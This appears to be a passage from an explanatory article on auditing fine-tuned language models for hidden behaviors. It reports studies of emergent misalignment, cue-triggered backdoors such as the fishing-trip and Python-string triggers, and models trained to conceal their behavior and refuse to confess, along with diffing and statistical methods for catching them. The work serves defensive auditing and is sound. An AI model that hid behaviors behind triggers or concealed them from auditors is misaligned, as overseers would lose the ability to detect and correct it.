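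The two studies also differ in what a passing hypothesis establishes. Pope and colleagues' judge uses a paragraph of differences to decide which model a reply resembles. The agents in the other study state a specific claim, such as that gentle cats come out orange more often than angry ones, and fix the statistical test before collecting data. If that claim passes, the result is evidence about the cats' color rather than other differences between the pictures. However, the AI model that proposed the claim also wrote the prompts for the replication, so the pattern may depend on how that model words its requests for cat pictures.

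## Experiments on fine-tuned models with hidden behaviors

The personas planted by Pope and colleagues were easy to detect in one respect. A copy of Gemini instructed to answer like a narcissist will do so whenever someone asks for its opinions. By contrast, the behavior that an alignment audit looks for may appear in one reply out of thousands, or only after a particular cue, and the model may never describe it, even when asked.

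To study such cases, researchers use model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known behavior. Because they know the behavior in advance, they can count how often an auditing method finds it.

### A narrow fine-tune with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered, without warning, with code that contained a security flaw. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team was the first to find this effect, called emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show it on the same questions, and neither did models trained on insecure code that users in the training data had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

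*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a person screening the training data is more likely to overlook the subtle errors.

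Strong emergent misalignment is easy to detect with suitable questions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice, while the base model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. At those rates, comparing the number of misaligned answers in 20 replies from each model gives about 80% power.

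However, a single rate describes the change poorly. After training on wrong career advice, OLMo's rate differed widely across the 44 test questions and was generally highest on those about safety and harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares modified models on eight kinds of misaligned behavior and finds that models with the same rate on Betley's standard questions can differ across these eight kinds.

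### When the behavior depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues show that the same kind of misalignment can go undetected by the standard questions. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to Betley's eight standard questions, and it did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

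They found similar cues for other training data:

| Training | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Request to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Mention of a class and a legitimate purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |
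| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Request to answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The fish rates are for a single question, and the others are averages over all eight questions. The last row qualifies Wang and colleagues' finding that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, because their test questions did not include the cue. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, later training on harmless data brought the rate below half a percent even with the cue, but it did not remove the behavior.

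A cue can also be hard to guess. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, and every example came with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The models almost never gave their name as Hitler without this instruction, but some often did when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters.

### How many prompts it takes

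Suppose a cue occurs in a fraction q of the prompts from which a tester draws at random. A prompt lacks the cue with probability 1 − q, so n independent prompts all lack it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting the cue at least once, this has to be 5% or less:

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 20 / (−ln(1 − q)) ≈ 3/q

The approximation works because ln 20 is 2.996 and −ln(1 − q) is very close to q when q is small. A cue that appears in one prompt out of 100 takes about 300 prompts to find, and a cue that appears in one out of 10,000 takes about 30,000.

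Collecting more replies to the same prompts does not replace testing more prompts. A tester who collects 100 replies to each of 300 prompts also gets 30,000 replies, but the chance that at least one of the prompts contains the rarer cue is only 3%.

The tester needs even more prompts if the model misbehaves in only some of its replies to prompts with the cue. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the cue and the model gives misaligned answers to 8.7% of those prompts, as in the fishing trip example, the tester needs 3/(0.0001 × 0.087), or about 345,000, prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

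One bad reply from the modified model is not enough for a statistically significant result. If the base model never misbehaves and both models answer the same number of prompts, five bad replies give a one-sided p-value of about 1/2⁵, or 3%, while four give 6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. For an 80% chance of seeing at least five, the expected number of bad replies has to be about 6.7. If the cue appears in one prompt in 10,000, the test needs about 67,000 prompts for each model, even if the modified model misbehaves every time the cue appears.

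Omnibus tests have the same limit. If no sampled prompt contains the cue, and fine-tuning has changed nothing else, an MMD or classifier test can reject the null hypothesis only by chance. A proposer cannot describe the hidden behavior either, because the behavior does not appear in the replies it reads. If fine-tuning has also changed the length of the replies, as with the email assistant, the test and the proposer may detect only the difference in length.

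The 3/q limit assumes that the tester draws prompts at random and looks only at the replies. A tester who suspects the fish-recipe behavior can write a prompt bank in which every question mentions the sea, which raises q to 1. A tester without a suspicion can get around the limit by using an agent that chooses each prompt based on earlier replies, or by examining the model's internals, which may have changed even on prompts without the cue.

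### Agents that compare two models

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, researchers at Google DeepMind describe an agent that searches for differences between two models and checks them. In each of up to ten turns, it writes prompts, gets up to five replies per request from both models, and decides what to try next. The researchers instruct it to assume at first that the models are identical, to be wary of small samples, and to report no difference if its hypotheses fail. They ran it 50 times per comparison, each time from a different starting prompt.

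On real models, the agent found behaviors that nobody had asked it to look for. When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user had mentioned self-harm. For each pair of models, another model picked the three most interesting of nearly 50 findings, and the researchers made spot checks, so these examples don't show how many of the other findings were true.

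The controlled experiments are more informative. When both models were the same, the agent seldom reported a difference. To plant a behavior, the researchers then added a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French, only when a prompt met a certain condition. They paired each of three behaviors with each of seven conditions. All 50 starting prompts were in English, 4 mentioned an animal, and none contained a spelling error.

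The agent often solved these problems in part or in full. In one run, the model replied in French to prompts of under 30 words, and the agent reported that it did so for prompts shorter than about 175 characters. The agent was generally better at identifying the behavior than the condition that triggered it. In one case, spelling errors made the model write British English, but the agent reported only that the two models answered differently when asked whether they were Gemini.

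To test whether access to the base model helped, the researchers gave a nearly identical agent only the modified model. They used subtler changes here, such as replies about 10% longer than usual or different indentation in Python code. The agent that could compare both models almost always scored higher. When the indentation changed only for prompts that mentioned an animal, this agent noticed the new indentation but not its link to animals. The agent with one model reported that nearly all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were named Barnaby. That may well be true, but without the base model the agent could not tell whether fine-tuning had caused it.

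The agent also missed the hidden assumption about the user's gender, as both methods of Kempf and colleagues had. Like those methods, it noticed the shorter replies. It also reported that the fine-tuned model used less formatting and no longer reminded users that it was an AI when safety was at stake. The researchers attribute the miss to the model organism, whose training had changed much more than its makers intended. This explanation is fair to the agent, but ordinary fine-tuning also has side effects.

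### Fifty-six models that don't confess

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) introduces a much larger collection of model organisms, built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, but others depend on context. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Another inserts coded messages about AI welfare, but only when it appears to be producing training data.

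The team planted each behavior in two ways. They trained one version of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other on 40,000 documents describing invented evaluations in which the model had shown the behavior. Many of these models admitted their behavior when asked, so the team then trained each version not to confess. They trained one copy to imitate evasive answers and another with a stronger method that also penalized confessions. With 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions, the team produced 56 models.

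An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if another model judged any of them correct.

| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None, only conversation | 35.5% |
| Text continued without the chat format, many inputs | 58.0% |
| Messages written in the user's place, many inputs | 53.2% |
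| Replies with forced opening words, many inputs | 51.6% |
| Conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering of the internals toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to generate many inputs at once. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than plain conversation, partly because the agent seldom used them well. Both the other auditing agent's conversations and steering toward honesty misled the agent. When steered toward honesty, models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

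Having a model write the user's messages instead of its own can get around the 3/q limit, as it did with the model that favors Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found this behavior through conversation alone, since it had no reason to pose as someone from Anthropic. When the tool made the model write the user's messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. In the versions with weaker training against confession, the agent used this clue to identify the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations.

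These success rates measure only description. A run with one correct guess and nine false ones counts as a success, and a developer gets no indication of which guess is correct. The agent also works without the base model.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests two methods on AuditBench that do use a comparison. The first works on the weights. For each weight matrix, the difference ΔW between the modified model and the base model is a sum of simple parts,

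ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each part changes the matrix in a single direction and the strengths σ get smaller. The method keeps only the strongest part, adds it to the base model, and asks the result about its quirks. A post on the method, *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, explains the idea. In these models, most of each difference is concentrated in one or two directions. The strongest direction might contain the planted behavior and the weaker ones the training not to confess, so dropping the weaker ones could produce a model that talks. The post calls this explanation speculative.

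With 15 questions and ten guesses by GPT-5, the method identified the behavior in 85% to 98% of cases for models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% for models trained on conversations. At best, the method undoes the training against confession, which helps only if the model could describe its behavior before that training. At that stage, models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time, and models trained on conversations 10.5%.

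The ICML paper's second method, adversarial decoding, exaggerates the differences between the token scores of the modified model and a reference model, so words that the modified model would otherwise almost never produce appear in its text. According to the paper, this method performs as well as the first. It also works without the base model if the reference is a model instructed to be safe.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that detects a hidden behavior without describing it. The tester names a suspected behavior and trains between 3% and 25% of the model's weights on it. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form then shows it more readily than one that doesn't. The method separated seven AuditBench models from their base model, Qwen3-14B. The tester must already suspect a specific behavior but doesn't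 need to know the cue that triggers it.

### Reading the change from the inside

Fine-tuning can also leave traces in a model's activations on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through the base model and the fine-tuned model. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the difference over all the texts.

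They read the average difference in two ways. One technique converts it into the words it most resembles. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". The other technique adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as the model generates text. The same model, with this addition, responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about tripling one's risk.

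The team gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what 33 model organisms had been trained on. A grader who knew the correct answers scored the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject and 4 or 5 meant specific details. An agent with the activation results and five questions to both models scored at least 2 for 91% of the organisms and at least 4 for 30%. An agent without the activation results reached those scores for only 39% and 1% of the organisms, even with 50 questions.

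This is good evidence that the method describes the subject of the fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that the method describes behavior, because a model trained on bad medical advice and one trained on good medical advice might both yield words about medicine. The method also can't test whether anything important has changed, since two different models will always have some average difference in activations.

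Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after training on wrong advice. They ranked the features by how much more active they had become, then tested whether the top 1,000 affected behavior. The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers when they strengthened a feature they call the "toxic persona", and the misaligned models behaved better when they weakened it.

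The feature was more active in every emergently misaligned model the researchers examined, and its activity sometimes increased before misaligned answers appeared in their samples. It therefore detects the change and provides a readable label for it. But the researchers found the feature by studying models they knew to be misaligned, and it might not respond to a different problem, such as a secret loyalty.

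*Diff Mining* needs only the scores that both models give to possible next tokens. For a token v after the text x, it computes

Δᵛ(x) = score in the modified model − score in the base model

at each of the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most, and then it counts which tokens appear on these lists most often.

As in log-probability tracking, reading the scores reveals changes that sampling would miss. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" at some point in an unrelated text from one in a billion to one in a million. We would need about 3 million samples at that point for a 95% chance of seeing the word at least once. But its score rises by about ln 1,000, or 6.9, relative to the other tokens, which we can detect by running each model on the text once.

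The hardest test of the method used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false claims about what AI reward models prefer and had then been trained to conceal them. One claim was that reward models like chocolate in recipes, even where it makes no sense. Another concerned the programming language Kotlin. The top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", and at least a third of the 52 claims had related tokens in the list. The weight-difference method did much worse on a model of this kind. Its ten guesses included none of the claims when it used only the strongest direction, and three claims when it used two or three directions.

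The third is a count by people who already knew the claims. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would not learn that the model adds it to recipes, and the token "math" is an even looser match for a claim about reassuring users that math is hard. The method gives a list of subjects to investigate, and the list depends on the texts. For a claim about color words in Spanish replies, the method produced color words only when the texts included languages other than English.

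Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained modified language models to describe their own changes in a sentence (*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*). They made 4,760 modified versions of a model, each of which brings up its own topic, such as basketball, only if the user's message starts with a certain three-digit code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on 4,660 of these versions. With the adapter added, a modified model should name its topic when asked what it was trained on.

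On the 100 remaining models, the adapter for a small Qwen model scored 4.76 out of 5. Asking directly without the adapter scored 1.21, and guessing based on 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as a tester who knew the secret code. Random prompts would almost never contain such a code, so the adapter clearly avoids the 3/q limit.

This only partly avoids the problem, however. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of the 100 codes right for any of the five models tried. An adapter trained on hidden topics also failed on models trained on news stories, scoring 1.25. The adapter's training question presupposes a topic, so the adapter describes a change without testing whether there is one.

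### Are model organisms too easy?

Minder and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to this kind of evidence. Every example in a narrow training set has the same subject, so a model can improve its predictions by keeping that subject active all the time. Ordinary post-training covers many subjects and goals, so it offers no such shortcut. Methods that detect a constant trace may therefore look much better on model organisms than they would on updates to commercial models.

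To test this explanation, they removed the trace from three models by replacing that part of each modified model's activations with the base model's. All three then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, and two predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the trace came from overfitting. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data also weakened the trace. When the data contained equal amounts of unrelated and original fine-tuning text, none of the agents averaged above 2 out of 5.

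AuditBench supports the objection. Tools that use a model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by three to four points, however the team had planted the behavior. Someone who had tested only the first kind of model would have recommended tools that lower success on models with the stronger training. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat plain conversation with the model by more than 2.1 points.

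Better methods can detect fainter traces. *Diff Mining* found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture, up to two unrelated texts for each fine-tuning document, and an agent given those tokens also scored higher. Part of the difficulty therefore came from the earlier method. But the mixtures still had one main subject to find, and an update with hundreds of purposes would not have one.

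Many real fine-tunes are also narrow. A company that trains an assistant on its customer emails is doing much the same thing as researchers who make model organisms. Minder and colleagues found weaker but partly readable traces in models adapted to a particular field. Their method may therefore be more useful to such a company than to the developer of a general chatbot.

Making model organisms more realistic can also remove the behavior they are supposed to have. *Activation Oracles*, a 2025 paper on training models to explain activations, fine-tuned two models on each of three datasets: risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice and bad medical advice, all mixed with ordinary chat data. Only one of the six resulting models, a Qwen model trained on the financial advice, showed significant emergent misalignment, in 18% of its answers. The other five look harmless on the ten standard questions,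 but those questions cannot show whether the chat data removed the misalignment or, as with the fish recipes, confined it to prompts that resemble the bad advice.

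## Combining detection and description in an audit of fine-tuning

Unlike researchers who train a model organism, a company that has fine-tuned an assistant doesn't know which behavior to look for. It needs an omnibus test for changes that nobody expected, descriptions of those changes, and directed tests for the harms it already fears. Researchers have tested some ways of combining these, including two that treat the audit as a series of bets.

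### A bet on a readable score

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) choose a behavior that a program can score from 0 to 1, such as toxicity, and compare the two models' distributions of scores, so a developer knows which behavior a detected change concerns. Their method extends the test from *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing* (2023) by adding a tolerance for changes too small to matter.

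As with e-values, a bettor starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis:

1. Send a prompt to both models and score the replies. Let b be the base model's score and b′ the modified model's.
2. Convert each score into a number between −½ and ½ with a small neural network φ, trained only on scores from earlier prompts.
3. Multiply the bettor's wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
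4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, which is $20 at the 5% level, stop and report a change. Otherwise, retrain φ with the new scores and continue.

Suppose first that ε is zero. If the models have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the multiplier averages 1 no matter what φ has learned. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%, even if the auditor checks after every prompt.

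When ε is positive, the null hypothesis is that the distance between the models is at most ε. This distance is the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any allowed network can produce. Under this hypothesis, the multiplier averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1.

Suppose a perfect judge scores each of the email assistant's replies 1 for harmful advice and 0 otherwise. The best bet multiplies the wealth by 1.61 when only the modified model's reply is harmful, and by 0.39 when only the base model's is. If the two models give harmful replies independently, the first case occurs on 3.96% of prompts and the second on 0.96%. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by 0.0098 per prompt on average, so reaching $20 takes roughly 300 prompts. In practice it takes longer, because the network has to learn the bet first.

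A tolerance of ε reduces this growth by ε. At ε = 0.0038, the wealth takes roughly 500 prompts to reach $20. At ε = 0.01, it shrinks on average, even though the distance between the models is almost 0.03. Richter and colleagues' guarantee that the test will eventually detect a distance above ε holds only if the network finds bets that keep the wealth growing, and here no such bet exists. An auditor should therefore calculate the growth rate for the smallest harm that matters before choosing ε.

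### Toxicity, translation and the choice of tolerance

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning them on unsafe replies, and saved ten versions of each during the process. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least changed versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below 5%. Each of these rates comes from only 24 runs, so one false positive adds 4.2 percentage points.

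To set a tolerance ε for toxicity, the researchers measured the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, which was 0.0038. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks. Toxicity rose in all five cases, and the test detected every increase at this tolerance. The most toxic version, fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. Detection rates fell as the researchers raised ε towards 0.076, the distance between Llama 3 and the version trained to refuse less.

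For translation, ε was set to the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. This distance was 0.0072 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the test distinguished that model from Aya 23, a multilingual model, in nearly all runs after 100 prompts.

The same rule gave a very different result for larger models. Worked examples raised the translation score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.079 to 0.121, so ε became 0.0604. The larger Aya model scored 0.123, over 50% higher than Llama 3 without examples, but the test found no difference between them in up to 600 prompts because ε allowed for differences as large as a change of prompt could produce.

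A tolerance based on temperature may be reasonable for translation, but it would be a bad way to limit harm. If a higher temperature makes a model more toxic, this tolerance would allow the same amount of toxicity from fine-tuning. For harmful advice, a company should begin with the increase it is willing to accept, such as half a percentage point. It also has to use the same network and sample size each time, because the estimated distance kept rising as Richter and colleagues gave the network more training data.

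They state that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger. It also needs a reliable score, which is hard to produce for behaviors such as deception. One test can cover several scores, but setting a separate tolerance for each score requires separate tests and a correction for the number of tests.

### Letting a language model choose the bet

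In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) develop the score as new texts or images arrive, rather than fixing it beforehand. A language model proposes yes/no questions that might separate recent items from older ones, and the next bet uses the answers. The paper compares this readable bettor with one that uses embeddings and with an average of the two. Each method had 30 items from before the change for comparison.

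In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The readable bettor detected the change fastest and learned questions such as whether the review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. The researchers had aimed a fixed monitor at ambiance in advance by embedding example texts about it, but this monitor was slow because the embedding represented the concept poorly.

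The bettors ranked differently on notes that an AI system had drafted for rheumatologists at a San Francisco hospital. After a known update, the drafts were shorter and had a different structure, and the embedding bettor detected this sooner than the readable one. The hospital's AI team still found the readable bettor more useful because it pointed to possible improvements. Averaging the two bettors gave the best or nearly the best results in every experiment.

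This method monitors one stream over time, whereas an audit of fine-tuning compares two models on the same prompts. Its guarantee covers the average time until a false alarm and is only approximate when the comparison set is small. The results still support using readable and unreadable tests together, since neither was always faster.

### An audit of the email assistant

Suppose the company has 6,000 prompts, 600 on each of ten topics. It randomly splits each topic's prompts equally among three sets, for search, confirmation and a final reserve, so each set has 2,000 prompts. The modified model answers every prompt once and the base model answers every prompt twice, which gives 18,000 replies.

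| Step | Prompts used | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the base model with itself | All | Tested for individual tests, proposed here for the whole audit |
| Run an omnibus test in each topic | Search | The tests are established, their use here is a proposal |
| Show the proposer the most characteristic replies | Search | Tested on other collections of text |
| Confirm the hypotheses | Confirmation | Tested on modified models |
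| Test for harms named in advance | Confirmation | Tested for toxicity |
| Estimate the undescribed difference | Reserve | Proposal |

The permutation procedure already limits false alarms from sampling, but comparing the base model with itself can also reveal faults, such as the missing space that made MMD reject every time in one commercial audit. To catch such faults, the second set of base replies should come from the same servers and software as the modified model's replies. With ten topics tested at the 5% level, two or more false alarms would occur about 9% of the time and three or more about 1% of the time, so three would be a good reason to look for a fault. The company should also give both sets of base replies to the proposer, because any hypothesis that later passes must be a false alarm.

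For the omnibus test, the company trains a classifier on half of each topic's search prompts and tests it on the other half, with a threshold of 0.5% per topic because there are ten topics. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) discusses merging sequential tests, which a company could do if it wanted only one overall answer. In this example, all ten tests reject the null hypothesis because the modified model's replies are shorter on every topic.

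The company already knew about the difference in length. It can remove most of this difference by having the base model answer the search prompts again with an instruction to be brief, then repeating the test. The instruction may change other behavior too, so this comparison is only for finding hypotheses.

If the harm affects only questions about money, dividing the question bank by topic makes the harm easier for a classifier to learn. About 31 of the 100 modified replies used to train the money classifier contain harmful advice, compared with about 40 of the 1,000 that would be used to train a classifier for the whole bank.

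Next, the company chooses which replies the proposer should read. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a classifier's predictions on individual held-out examples show where two distributions differ. The proposer can therefore read the 20 held-out replies from each model that the classifier most confidently assigns to the right model. Zhong and colleagues similarly used a classifier to choose texts for GPT-3. Even 20 random replies about money would contain about six pieces of harmful advice.

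The proposer may still return to the same theme. Pope and colleagues' method has an optional step to address this, in which a language model summarizes the themes of earlier hypotheses and the proposer has to look for different ones. In this audit, each hypothesis should make one short claim, so that a confirmed hypothesis doesn't contain false details.

The company writes down the hypotheses, the tests, and a list of ten harms it fears before anyone looks at the confirmation replies. If the judge has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, the directed test has about 97% power to detect a rise in harmful advice from 1% to 4%, using 2,000 replies from each model and a significance threshold of 0.5% for each harm.

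The judge would flag about 36 of the base model's replies and 83 of the modified model's, a difference far larger than expected by chance. In the money topic the counts would be about 4 and 51, and in the other nine topics together they would be about 32 each. The directed test would find the harm even if the proposer had missed it, and the counts by topic would show that it is in the money topic. People should first label some replies from both models to check that the judge's error rates are similar on each.

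### Should the omnibus test act as a gate?

Continuing an audit only if an initial omnibus test rejects the null hypothesis is a bad rule for rare harms, although it could save a company money.

In the earlier example, each reply has 1,000 independent measurements, and fine-tuning shifts one of them by half a standard deviation. With 200 replies from each model, the best omnibus test has about 14% power, while a directed test of the shifted measurement has almost 100%. If the company runs the directed test only after the omnibus test rejects, it finds the change at most about 14% of the time.

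The savings are also small. Testing ten harms on 4,000 replies takes 40,000 judgments. Pope and colleagues' judge processed roughly 770 tokens per judgment at $0.10 per million tokens, so these judgments would cost about $3. Longer replies and a better judge might raise this to $50 or $100, which is still very little compared with the harm a dangerous assistant could do if released.

The directed tests need their own correction for multiple comparisons, even with the gate. If the two models behave identically, the gate limits the chance of any later false alarm to 5%, however many directed tests follow. But fine-tuning has almost certainly changed something. If a real change in response length opens the gate, for example, the gate no longer protects against false claims about harm.

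The gate makes more sense if doctors have to judge every reply. Even then, a cheap judge that looks for the specific harm would be a better filter than an omnibus test. In the example above, doctors would read only the 119 flagged replies, plus a sample of the others to estimate how many cases the judge misses.

Directed tests can't replace the omnibus test either. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) describes auditing a language model service using a score fitted to one suspected substitute model. If the provider has instead made the original model's likely replies even more likely, the test based on this score never rejects the null hypothesis.

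A betting audit can run both kinds of test without a gate. The auditor puts 50 cents on an omnibus bet and 50 cents on a directed one, and stops when the total reaches $20. If only the directed bet succeeds, it has to grow fortyfold instead of twentyfold. Detecting the rise in harmful advice then takes about 70 more prompts than the original 300.

The omnibus results are still useful for deciding where to search. The company can give the proposer more attempts in topics where the classifier does well, as long as it doesn't skip the other topics.

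### How much remains undescribed

Even after the hypotheses pass, the company doesn't know how much of the difference they cover. To estimate this, it can train two classifiers to identify which model produced each reply. One uses only the judge's scores for the hypotheses and the harms, and the other uses those scores plus the full text. The company trains both on the search and confirmation replies and compares their AUCs on the reserve.

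Suppose the first classifier has an AUC of 0.90 and the second 0.98. The gap of 0.08 means the text contains clues to the model's identity that the descriptions don't capture. If the gap is close to zero, the descriptions account for nearly everything the full-text classifier can use.

The measured gap will be too small if a weak full-text classifier misses real differences, and too large if the judge scores a described behavior crudely, for example by labeling replies "short" when the text reveals their exact length. Because training involves chance, results also vary between runs. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) reports this variation separately from the uncertainty due to a limited test set, and an audit should do the same for the gap.

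An undescribed difference can be harmful even when the gap is small. If harmful advice rises from 1% to 4% and nothing else changes, even a classifier that recognizes it perfectly has an AUC of only 0.515. The harm would then contribute a gap of 0.015, and the standard error of the AUC with 4,000 reserve replies is about 0.009. In the money topic, the gap would be 0.15 with a standard error of about 0.03, which is easy to detect.

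These figures assume that reply length is the same in both models. If length alone reveals which model wrote almost every reply, harmful advice can hardly raise the AUC. The company should therefore calculate the gap by topic and repeat the calculation with brief replies from the base model.

The gap can also guide another search. The most useful replies to show the proposer are those that the full-text classifier identifies correctly and the other classifier gets wrong. VibeCheck already looks for new scales in a similar way.

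### Splitting and reusing data

The three-way split leaves fewer replies for each step. Some tests avoid this loss through cross-fitting, in which two halves of the data swap roles. *Large Language Models for Statistical Inference* (2025) uses one half of the texts as context for a language model and tests for a difference on the other, then swaps the halves and combines the results with a correction. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) combines cross-fitting with a tolerance for small differences.

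Cross-fitting suits the omnibus test, which only has to produce a number. A proposer would generate a separate list of hypotheses from each half of the replies, and the two lists may not match. The company could test each list on the other half, but it would then have no unused replies for checking a revised hypothesis.

The company can test many hypotheses on the same confirmation replies if it wrote them all down beforehand and corrects for their number. But it can't reword a hypothesis after seeing the result and test it again on those replies. For example, if "gives riskier advice" fails but the flagged replies are all about pensions, the company needs new data to test "gives riskier advice about pensions". Madras and colleagues leave reusing data and modifying hypotheses as open problems, even for their own method.

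Reusing the base model's replies for every later version saves money but makes the audits depend on each other. If 2,000 base replies happen to include only 12 with harmful advice when we would expect 20, every later version will look more harmful relative to the base model than it is. Reusing the prompts is worse, because a team that keeps adjusting the assistant until it passes will eventually fit it to those prompts. Each release candidate therefore needs new confirmation prompts.

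### What an auditor may conclude

| Omnibus test | Proposed hypotheses | Directed tests | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | None confirmed | No rejection | No change found of a size that these tests could detect on these prompts |
| No rejection | None confirmed | Rejection | The named harm has probably increased, and the omnibus test lacked the power to detect it |
| Rejection | None confirmed | No rejection | Detected but not described |
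| Rejection | Some confirmed | No rejection | Partly described, with the AUC gap as a rough guide to the rest |
| Rejection | Some confirmed | Rejection | The named harm has probably increased, and other behavior has changed too |

If none of the tests reject the null hypothesis, the auditor should report the largest increase in harm that is consistent with the data. Suppose the judge flags 36 of the base model's 2,000 replies and 40 of the modified model's. The difference is not significant, but given the judge's error rates from before, the true rate of harmful advice could have risen by as much as about 1.15 percentage points. For a service that sends a million replies a day, that would be about 11,500 more harmful replies.

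*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows how much detection depends on the type of change. The paper applies a betting test to simulated services in which 30% of the replies come from an altered source. With at most 200 replies, the test detected other models more than 99% of the time, but a change in temperature less than 1% of the time. The paper treats a failure to detect a change as indeterminate, which is more accurate than saying the service passed.

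Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, make a similar point about auditors who choose their prompts as they go. Such an audit can prove that a model has a weakness but not, in general, that it has none, because a weak auditor can miss what a better one would find. They prove that passing the audit can certify the model as a whole only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness that affects more than a set share of inputs, and only as the number of tests grows without limit.

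"Detected but not described" means that the models differ on these prompts, but nobody has found a readable claim about the difference that holds up when tested. This result does not show whether the difference is harmful. The auditor should first check the comparison of the base model with itself, because a software fault could explain the result. If that comparison finds no difference, the proposer can read more of the replies that the full-text classifier identifies, and a developer with access to the weights can look for changes in the activations.

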